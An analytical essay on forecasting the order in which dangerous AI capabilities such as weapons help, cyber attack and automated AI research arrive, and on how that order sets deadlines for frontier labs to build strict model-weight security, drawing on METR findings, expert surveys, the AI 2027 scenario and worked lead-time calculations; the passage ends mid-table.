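Companies often ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them, and the answers vary enormously. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was about double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a factor of four very unlikely if read literally. It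 would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people's perceived gains differed from their actual gains. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey the company relied on was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

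A better check would start with scores for every internal model on tests the company hadn't trained its models for. Evaluators would also need figures on the company's training compute, staff numbers and spending on experiments to rule out other causes. Randomly assigning research tasks to people with and without AI would measure AI's effect on those tasks, but it wouldn't show whether the extra work led to better models. Ideally, a second group would repeat the analysis, and somebody would do the same at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

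METR had access to much of this data at Anthropic, but the public can't check most of its work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made the findings harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. The missing evidence is therefore a bigger reason for caution than METR's finances.

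### Scarce computing power

People who expect automated research to cause explosive progress point out that a company could run huge numbers of AI researchers at once. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, who says perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company might replace them with thousands or millions of copies of a model.

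The main objection is that researchers also need chips to run experiments. If there were a million AI researchers, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. A simple formula from economics gives the rate of progress as Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where L is the amount of research work and C is the computing power for experiments, both compared with before. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, describes how much progress depends on research work as opposed to computing. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when computing power stays fixed.

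| Increase in research work | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 5.7 times |

If a is 0.3, the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report would roughly double the rate of progress, as METR found. Both figures could therefore be right, with computing power already limiting progress. Alternatively, the staff may be overestimating their gain, and a real fourfold gain would produce the same doubling if a is 0.5.

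OpenAI's researchers seem to find computing power scarcer than people. When they were asked what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, their median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The answer about computing power gives a rough upper limit on how much the agents help. If losing 30 percent of a team's computing power slows it by at most 30 percent, agents worth that much make the team at most 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. This is weak evidence because the questions were hypothetical and the period was short, but it suggests a smaller effect at OpenAI than METR found at Anthropic.

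One reply to the objection is that AI can make better use of the chips, for example by speeding up training code or choosing more promising experiments. Companies are also buying more chips. METR looked for bottlenecks in training compute, experiment compute, data and algorithmic progress, and saw no evidence that any would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. A shortage of computing power might never stop progress, but staff could become ever more productive while models improve only a little faster.

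Each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty. Suppose a company doubles its models' ability in 12 months, and the next doubling needs 60 percent more research. If the better models make research 30 percent faster, the next doubling takes 14.8 months and progress slows. If they make it 80 percent faster, the next doubling takes 10.7 months, and later doublings will keep getting shorter as long as the same pattern holds.

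Cunningham and colleagues calculated that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's result doesn't contradict this, because a company can move to a faster pace and stay there, particularly if it keeps adding chips. But METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and thinks there is a significant risk that better models will accelerate progress further.

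## How the order of arrival is forecast, and how well

A company planning its security years ahead has to predict both whether AI research will keep speeding up and which dangerous capability its models will reach next. Forecasters extend measured trends, reason about which kinds of work AI learns most easily, survey experts, and build detailed scenarios and forecasting models. Most of them study one capability at a time, so predicting the order requires combining forecasts that measure different things.

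### Extending a measured trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known trend, METR's time horizon for software work. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and treats the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

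Extending the trend assumes the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, but the rate depends on which models the calculation includes. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update found one every 89 days since 2024. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's figure since 2023 as about 129 days.

In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 more times, or log₂(167/16), to reach a month. The same model's horizon at 80 percent success was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so reaching a month at that success rate would take about 5.8 doublings. The table's starting date is April 2026.

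| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50 percent success | Month-long tasks at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (February 2027) | 17 months (September 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (June 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (April 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 8 or 32 hours, every date in the middle column shifts by one doubling time, or three to seven months.

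A larger problem is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to a dangerous capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80 percent horizon this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the predicted date about six months earlier. By August the group was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

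Forecasters also disagree about whether doubling times will get shorter. Going from 3.1 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months at a steady four months each, or 25 months if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that keeps steepening in this way, but that doesn't rule out a later change.

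METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. In METR's follow-up work, agents did much worse when reviewers judged their output as a whole. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes extrapolations of METR's chart badly misleading, and that the gap between them and real work is growing. He points out that between June and October 2026, the length of research task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predict.

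OpenAI's figures support him on the current gap. Its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50 percent horizon on real research was probably under four hours. Part of the difference from METR's 16 hours arises because METR times contractors who start without any background, like new hires, and would take longer than an OpenAI researcher who knows the code. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so anyone who plans security around METR's figures should expect automated research somewhat later than the table suggests.

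In principle, trends could predict the order in which capabilities arrive. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels. If two domains both double every four months and the first has a time horizon ten times as long, the second will reach any given horizon about 13 months after the first. A hundredfold difference makes the lag about 27 months. But METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about how far behind laboratory work might be.

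### Which work AI learns most easily

Programming and hacking tasks have clear results, such as whether a program passes its tests or an attempt to break into a practice computer works, so a developer can let a model attempt huge numbers of them and reward each success. The developer also has a great deal of public code to train on. Laboratory work has neither advantage, because experiments are slow and much of the skill is never written down.

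If a computer could check one coding attempt a minute, a thousand computers would check 1.44 million attempts a day. If a laboratory experiment takes a week, a thousand laboratory benches would produce about 143 results a day, or one ten-thousandth as many.

On this argument, coding and hacking should come early, laboratory skill late, and AI research somewhere in between. A model can test a small research idea quickly, but finding out whether it improves a leading model may take a training run that lasts months. Karnofsky chooses his tripwires on the related assumption that AI would work as a remote employee does, so he considers software flaws but not spying in person.

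The laboratory trial with novices fits this argument, since models helped much less with lab work than with written work. Evidence on research judgement, which people often expect to be hard to automate, also gives the argument some support. According to AI Futures' August update, early results from P-Zero Research show Claude Opus 5 matching human experts at choosing promising research ideas, but the tasks had answers that a tester can verify. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement on everyday projects.

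But a model can cross a biological threshold by giving good advice, without doing laboratory work, and it can learn much of what it needs from textbooks and papers. It could cross a threshold for advising novices before it becomes a strong hacker, even if models are decades from running a laboratory. The argument also includes no dates. It helps predict which skills will improve fastest, but a company still has to work out which skills each threshold requires.

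### Asking experts

Surveys are based on the assumption that people who know a field can foresee its progress, or that the median of many guesses is better than any single guess. Several come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how new AI abilities would change that risk.

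The institute also runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title through their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

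Some of these forecasts already have outcomes.

| Survey | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk study | When will AI match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments? | Most said after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025 |
| Survey on the laboratory trial, 77 forecasters | What share of novices with AI models will finish the core tasks? | 27 percent | 5.2 percent |
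| LEAP, November–December 2025 | What will be the best score on a set of hard programming problems in 2026? | 14 percent | 33 percent soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | What will METR's longest 80 percent horizon be by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert had not expected a score of 33 percent until the end of 2030. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so the new score meant five correct answers. But the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

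Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecaster expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent. Virologists did worst, expecting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Superforecasters expected 8 percent without AI and 16 percent with it. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly luck.

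These errors suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves at computer work and overestimate how much that improvement helps people with physical work. If so, the delay between the two kinds of capability may be longer than experts think. But the evidence for the overestimate comes from one trial, whose models often gave bad advice of a kind that newer models don't. After learning the results, the forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 one, which may be too large a correction.

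Even a forecast that comes true may be a poor guide to danger. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, but the forecasters in the laboratory survey, asked later about a similar disaster, still gave a median of 0.3 percent, and lowered it to 0.2 percent after the trial. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, but the later group doesn't seem to have thought the test score raised the danger fivefold, as the earlier group had predicted.

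The 2025 study gives a reason to protect weights against theft. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. This fell to 0.4 percent if leading models had closed weights and strong jailbreak protection, and DNA suppliers screened customers and orders. A thief who published the weights would remove the first two protections.

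LEAP's longer-range forecasts are harder to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. The experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or answered the two questions without comparing them.

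Very few surveys ask about order. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and how. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance. Forecasters most often expected cyber attacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. This suggests that they expect cyber harm before biological harm, but an attack needs an attacker as well as a capability, so the first harm may not come from the first dangerous capability to arrive.

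Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, the experts rated the severity of 24 risks over five years, and they could see each other's reasons and change their answers. One category combined weapons and cyber attacks, and another, "dangerous capabilities", included weapons, hacking and AI development. The experts gave the latter a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, meaning more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. This figure may help a government decide how much to spend on AI risk, but a company can't use it to decide whether to prepare for weapons or hacking first, because it covers both.

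### Scenarios and models

A scenario describes in detail how events might unfold, with each development leading to the next. The AI Futures Project published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its coding and then its research during 2027. The scenario assumes that its authors have found the most important causes and that no large surprise interrupts them. Its advantage is that its predictions have dates, so anyone can check them.

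Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75 percent. They were grading their own scenario, and the figure depends on which measures they include and how they combine them.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* applies RAND's levels separately to the theft of weights and the theft of research secrets, drawing partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached SL3 by mid-2026. When the group checked this in August, security had fallen behind the scenario, as had capability. The group thought that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve an SL3 rating because they weren't secure against their own AI agents, though their protection of the weights alone might be better.

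The group also maintains a mathematical model of AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made the model less dependent on METR's horizon and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles every d months, so going from the current uplift U to the required uplift V takes d × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)) months.

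Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for full automation of coding, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. An Anthropic staff survey suggested an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, would push it back to spring 2030.

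In August Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave about the same date. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had chosen the inputs for all three. Three months later METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the whole group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

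They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put a 50 percent chance on its arrival before 2029. Their simpler calculations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among runs of their full model that match METR's figure, the median is February 2027.

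Other forecasters had also expected slower progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the new forecasts depend heavily on METR's report, which covers one company and leaves out most of its key evidence. If Ord's lower estimate of the speedup is right, the surprise was much smaller. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says he thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is possible but less than 50 percent likely, and worries that some people are overreacting. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a long pause would make the dates later.

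### The order so far

The table shows when companies declared that a model had crossed a threshold, or might have done so.

| Date | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: helping novices make known weapons | Precaution; Anthropic made its first firm finding in September 2026 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: High capability in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: High capability in cyber | Precaution |
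| September 2026 | OpenAI: Critical capability in cyber | Working exploits in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: dramatic acceleration of AI research | Current pace and expected progress |
| Not crossed as of November 2026 | Anthropic: replacing top experts in developing new weapons | Trials with experts |

From top to bottom, the order of arrival is biology, cyber attack, then AI research. This matches Anthropic's early expectation that AI would first raise the risk from non-state attackers. But the first three dates are when a company could no longer rule out a capability, which may be long before anyone demonstrates it.

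*AI and Biological Risk*, an online post, predicted that AI would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons by late 2025. Anthropic took its precaution before that date and made its firm finding most of a year after it. Whether the forecast was too late or too early depends on which of the two counts as arrival.

The order is different when judged by what models have been shown to do, with cyber attack first, AI research second and biology last. Models completed a simulated attack on a whole network in April 2026 and broke into real organisations' systems during the year. METR then found good, though disputed, evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. No published laboratory trial has yet shown that a model makes novices much more successful at biology work. This is the order one would expect from how easily a computer can check each kind of work. Biology's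 place is the least certain, because nobody has published such a trial with the newest models.

The thresholds also differ in difficulty. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber describes an ability that few human teams have, while its High level for biology describes meaningful help for someone with basic training. If OpenAI had set its first cyber threshold at finding simple software flaws, cyber attack might have come first on the declared dates too. There is no common unit to correct for this, because testers measure hacking in hours of expert work, laboratory help in the share of novices who succeed, and research automation in how much faster models improve. These measures alone can't establish whether a model that completes hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours is more dangerous than one that doubles the pace of research.

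The two most recent crossings might have happened in the opposite order. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold, though Cotra thought it already had. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, which would be before OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. However, Astra may have had that capability for some time before the announcement.

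Some company frameworks suited this sequence better than others. OpenAI's single High standard didn't depend on the order in which capabilities arrived. Anthropic correctly predicted which capability would be declared first, but its current policy has no threshold for cyber attack, the dangerous capability that has been demonstrated most clearly so far.

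## How different orders change the date at which strict security is needed

A company can turn a forecast order into a start date for its security work with a short calculation. It needs four inputs for each dangerous capability:

- the month when a model with the capability first exists inside the company;
- the weakest thief who could cause a catastrophe with that model;
- the security level that stops that thief;
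- the lead time for that level, counted from the company's present security.

For each capability, the deadline for starting security work is the month the capability arrives minus the time needed to build the security it requires. The company has to meet the earliest of these deadlines. The earliest deadline may come from a capability that arrives late, if that capability requires strict security, which takes much longer to build than SL3.

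The example below uses invented numbers, with today as month 0.

| Input | Weapons help for novices | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Month 6 | Month 24 |
| Weakest dangerous thief | A criminal or terrorist group | A state with large data centres |
| Level that stops the thief | SL3 | Strict security |
| Lead time | 12 months | 36 months |
| Work should have begun | 6 months ago | 12 months ago |

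Strict security is needed when the model automates research, even though the weapons capability arrives a year and a half earlier. A company that began all its security work six months ago would have SL3 ready exactly when it needed it, but would finish strict security in month 30, six months after its model had automated research.

In general, the later capability sets the date if its extra lead time is longer than the gap between the two arrivals. Here the extra lead time is 24 months and the gap is 18, so automated research sets the date. The weapons capability would set it only if automated research arrived after month 30.

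The lead times are invented but plausible. Twelve months is the top of RAND's range for SL3. For strict security, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that aimed to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. IFP, a US think tank, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if national security depended on SL5 tomorrow, the country would still be years away from it.

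### Choosing the thief and the level

A stolen model helps some thieves more than others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. Most attackers, such as states and criminal groups, already have some of the rungs, which include money, staff, materials and expertise, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The weakest dangerous thief is the attacker with the fewest resources who could still cause the harm with the model's help. A model can add knowledge but not data centres, so the thief in the automated research column has to be a state or something close to one.

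Planning for the weakest thief gives only a minimum level of security. Stopping at that level assumes that stronger thieves would do little extra harm with the same model. If the company doubts this and decides to keep states from stealing the weapons model too, it needs strict security by month 6. Work should then have begun 30 months ago, which is 18 months earlier than if the company had kept to the minimum.

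Published recommendations also differ on the level of security needed. Google recommended SL2 for models that help with weapons, SL3 for models that accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Google emphasised that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use case for SL5 is a company approaching fully automated AI research. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, calls plans that stop at SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for powerful AI.

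This disagreement can change which capability sets the date. Suppose SL4 takes 24 months and is enough for automated research. Work on SL4 could then start as late as today, and the weapons capability would set the date instead, because work to secure against it had to start six months ago.

### Preparing early and switching on later

The calculation so far counts all the work on strict security together, but a company can do it in stages. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrates on what a company can't add at short notice, such as suitable buildings and chips with the right security features. Chip makers need years to develop those features, so a company has to request them before the designs are final.

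The measures that would slow researchers most can wait until activation. In the draft standard, the SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. The weights sit in smaller enclaves within that network, and the enclaves run only code the company has tested and signed.

In the example, a 36-month programme might consist of 30 months of preparation and six of activation. Preparation should still have begun 12 months ago, but the company could wait until month 18 to decide on activation. By then it would know much more about how close its models were to automating research.

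AI Lab Watch recommends the same approach. Its author thought companies didn't need SL5 yet but couldn't implement it immediately once they did, because doing so in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. This is the author's impression from talking to security specialists. The six-month figure is only a goal, which no AI company has shown it can meet.

### What a late company can do

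A company that misses the date can delay the dangerous model, restrict its use, or accept the risk of theft.

Delay works only if it begins before the model exists, since a thief can copy the weights on the first day. A company that fears losing its lead can also delay only so long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses a similar problem, with safety research in place of weight security. In the paper, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development so long that a rival overtakes. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped.

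In Gan's numerical scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and, with the permitted delay, can take up to 30. The safety research needed to meet the risk cap takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to it. If that research is less than 57 percent as productive as expected, it takes longer than 30 months, and no schedule can meet both the risk cap and the 30-month limit. Gan also finds that a late pause can't undo a breach of the risk cap that happened before the pause began.

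In the worked example, automated research arrives in month 24, and a 12-month delay gives the company until month 36 to put strict security in place. That work takes 36 months if it starts today, so if it overruns by a month, the company has to either exceed the permitted delay or leave the model exposed.

Restricting use means keeping fewer copies of the model, giving fewer people access, or keeping it away from systems that face the internet. This reduces the number of ways to steal the weights, but a determined state may still find one.

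A company that accepts the risk keeps using security it knows is too weak against states. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it was doing this.

### Four orders compared

The next table keeps the invented lead times and adds a third capability, cyber ability so strong that it would be catastrophic for a state to have the model. This capability also requires strict security. In the first three rows, the capabilities arrive in months 6, 15 and 24. In the last row, they arrive two months apart.

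| Order of arrival | SL3 due | Strict security due | Strict-security work should have begun | Latest month to activate it, if prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help (6), cyber (15), research (24) | Month 6 | Month 15 | 21 months ago | Month 9 |
| Cyber (6), weapons help (15), research (24) | Month 6 | Month 6 | 30 months ago | Today |
| Research (6), cyber (15), weapons help (24) | Month 6 | Month 6 | 30 months ago | Today |
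| Weapons help (6), cyber (8), research (10) | Month 6 | Month 8 | 28 months ago | Month 2 |

SL3 is due in month 6 in every row, whatever the order, because strict security includes everything SL3 requires. The order affects the date for strict security only by changing how soon AI gains a capability that a state could use to cause a catastrophe.

The order makes little difference to a company that has prepared nothing. It should have started preparing about two or more years ago, and even a 12-month delay would leave its weights exposed for a further 9 to 18 months. The order matters more to a company that has finished its preparations and can activate strict security in six months, because it determines whether that company can wait for one dangerous capability to appear before protecting itself against the next.

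**Help with weapons comes first.** This order is the easiest to handle. If the company starts on SL3 today, it will be ready in month 12, six months late. It could delay the model by six months and still keep its lead, or let only a few staff use the model.

A company also gets nine months' warning between the time its model can help with weapons and the time strict security is due. A prepared company could wait until its model crosses the weapons threshold in month 6, take another three months to decide, and still have strict security in place on time. An unprepared company needs four times as long as the nine months it would have.

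In the actual order of events, the warning was longer but still too short. Anthropic took its precaution over weapons risks in May 2025, and OpenAI found that Astra had Critical cyber capability sixteen months later. A company that began a 36-month security programme at the first announcement would finish in May 2028, 20 months after OpenAI's finding.

The warning is also vague, because a model's skill at giving weapons advice is weak evidence of when it will become a strong hacker or a good AI researcher. If a company has no cyber threshold, as in Anthropic's policy, it will count back from automated research in month 24 and plan to begin strict security nine months too late.

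If dangerous cyber capabilities arrive first, strict security is needed as soon as the first dangerous model exists, and the company's only advance notice comes from its own tests and forecasts. But it gets 18 months' warning before automated research, half the time it needs to build strict security from nothing.

Restricting use is more practical here than in the other orders, because a company can learn a lot from a strong hacking model without selling it widely. Karnofsky suggests a company might intensively assess how much such a model helps attackers and defenders before deploying it widely or developing a more powerful one. The company could also use that time to repair its own systems. But if it restricts only customer access, as OpenAI did with Astra, and its weight security stays near SL3, it still accepts the risk that a state will steal the weights.

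If automated research arrives first, strict security is needed by the same date as when cyber capabilities arrive first, but all three options for a company that misses that date are worse. Delay means going without the model that would help the company most. Restricting the model's use removes most of its value, because automated research needs many copies of the model, a lot of computing power and constant experiments.

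One fallback would be a small, very secure facility. IFP proposes that US agencies build a prototype SL4 or SL5 cluster, to which companies could transfer highly sensitive weights in an emergency. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. That is cheap for a leading AI company or a government, but the estimates are for a data centre that runs finished models. Moving a research model there would protect it, but the company would have to stop most of its training and experiments or do them elsewhere.

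If the company accepts the risk instead, a thief could use the stolen model to automate training its own models. IFP puts the US lead over China at about eight months and warns that weight theft could quickly erase that lead.

**If all three capabilities arrive within a few months**, the weapons capability gives two months' warning before strict security is due. Even a prepared company has to decide in month 2, before any of them has arrived. An unprepared company has to build SL3 and strict security at the same time, probably with the same scarce specialists, while criminals and states both have new reasons to attack it.

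Stepwise rules do worst in this order, because they require new security measures faster than anyone can build them. IFP describes a more extreme possibility, in which automated research produces jumps in ability like the one from Anthropic's Mythos every week or even every day. Any response that begins with a test result would then be too slow.

### Uncertain dates

So far the company in the example has known when each capability will arrive. Suppose instead that automated research is equally likely to arrive at any time between months 12 and 36. The average is still month 24, but if the company plans for that date, it has only a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. For a 90 percent chance, strict security has to be ready by about month 14, so work should have begun almost 22 months ago instead of 12.

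The lead time is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 24 to 48 months, and is independent of the arrival date, the start date for a 90 percent chance of being ready in time moves back to about 25 months ago.

The right target for the chance of being ready in time depends on how harmful it is to be late compared with being early. If a month of exposure is nine times as harmful as a month of unnecessary security, the right target is 90 percent. If the two are equally harmful, 50 percent is enough, and the uncertainty gives no reason to start early. Somebody who thinks strict security badly harms safety research might aim even lower. The case for starting early under uncertainty therefore depends on believing that theft is much worse than wasted effort.

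Strict security is also needed sooner when there are several dangerous capabilities. If cyber ability and automated research are each equally likely to arrive at any time between months 12 and 36, independently of each other, each arrives on average in month 24, but the earlier of the two arrives on average in month 20. Progress in the two fields is probably related, which would put the average for the earlier one between months 20 and 24.

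*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to adjust security measures in response to demonstrations of capability, but warns that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. In the calculation, a company that waits for a demonstration starts work in the month the capability arrives, so it is late by the whole lead time. The advice therefore suits the decision to activate strict security much better than the decision to start preparing it.

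### When open-weight models catch up

Late security may miss the period in which it could have helped. Suppose an open-weight model matches each dangerous model nine months after the dangerous model is built. If a model that can help with weapons is built in month 6 and SL3 is ready in month 12, the company protects that model for only three of the nine months.

Strict security will be ready in month 36 if work starts today. In all four orders, the last of the three dangerous capabilities arrives by month 24, and an open-weight model matches it by month 33. Strict security would therefore come too late to protect the first model with any of these capabilities.

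Strict security that comes too late for one model could still protect later ones. That matters little for weapons advice, because a novice needs only a model that is good enough. The protection is much more important for automated research, because each new generation of models gives a state another reason to steal the weights.

The lag may also grow. IFP cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead over China, and thinks policy could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Because many of the Chinese models are open-weight, a longer US lead could lengthen the lag, which would give a late security programme more time to be useful.

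If the company that builds the first dangerous model announces it, hospitals, software makers and governments also get a warning of roughly when they will face free models with the same ability.

### Capabilities that change each other's dates

Automated research could bring the other capabilities forward. AI Lab Watch estimates that AI as useful to a company as making its staff ten times faster would speed up AI progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. Suppose automated research arrives first, in month 6, and the pace of progress triples from then on. Cyber ability would arrive in month 9 instead of 15, and weapons help in month 12 instead of 24. The capabilities would all arrive within six months of one another instead of being spread over 18.

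This wouldn't change the date for strict security, which was already due in month 6. It would remove most of the time for developing treatments, repairing software or building other defences.

Partial automation can also make a forecast out of date before research is fully automated. If the forecast of month 24 assumed the old pace and progress doubles from today, automated research arrives in month 12, and work on security should have begun 24 months ago.

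Cyber ability mainly affects the lead time and the level of security needed. Suppose it arrives in month 6 and the company started its 36-month programme today, leaving 30 months of work. If the model's help cuts the remaining time by a third, strict security is ready in month 26, two months after automated research arrives. If it cuts the remaining time by half, strict security is ready in month 21, three months before automated research. Construction and staff vetting will probably speed up much less than software work. AI Lab Watch therefore suggests that companies start with the work that AI won't speed up much and any work that would let AI do more of the rest.

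Attackers also improve, particularly if one of them has stolen an earlier model. A defence that stopped a moderately capable state in month 6 may not stop the same state in month 24, so the company may need SL5 instead of the SL4 it had planned for. Even if AI helps the company do security work faster, there may be more of that work to do.

### Where the four views disagree

Supporters of the four views on strict security could all use this calculation, but they would put different inputs into it.

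| View | Disputed inputs | Observation that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Security should rise in steps | How early tests reveal an arrival; the lead time | A model crosses a threshold for strict security before a company that responded to its tests can finish building it |
| Automated research sets the deadline | Which capability first makes theft by a state catastrophic | A state causes a catastrophe with a stolen model that can't automate research |
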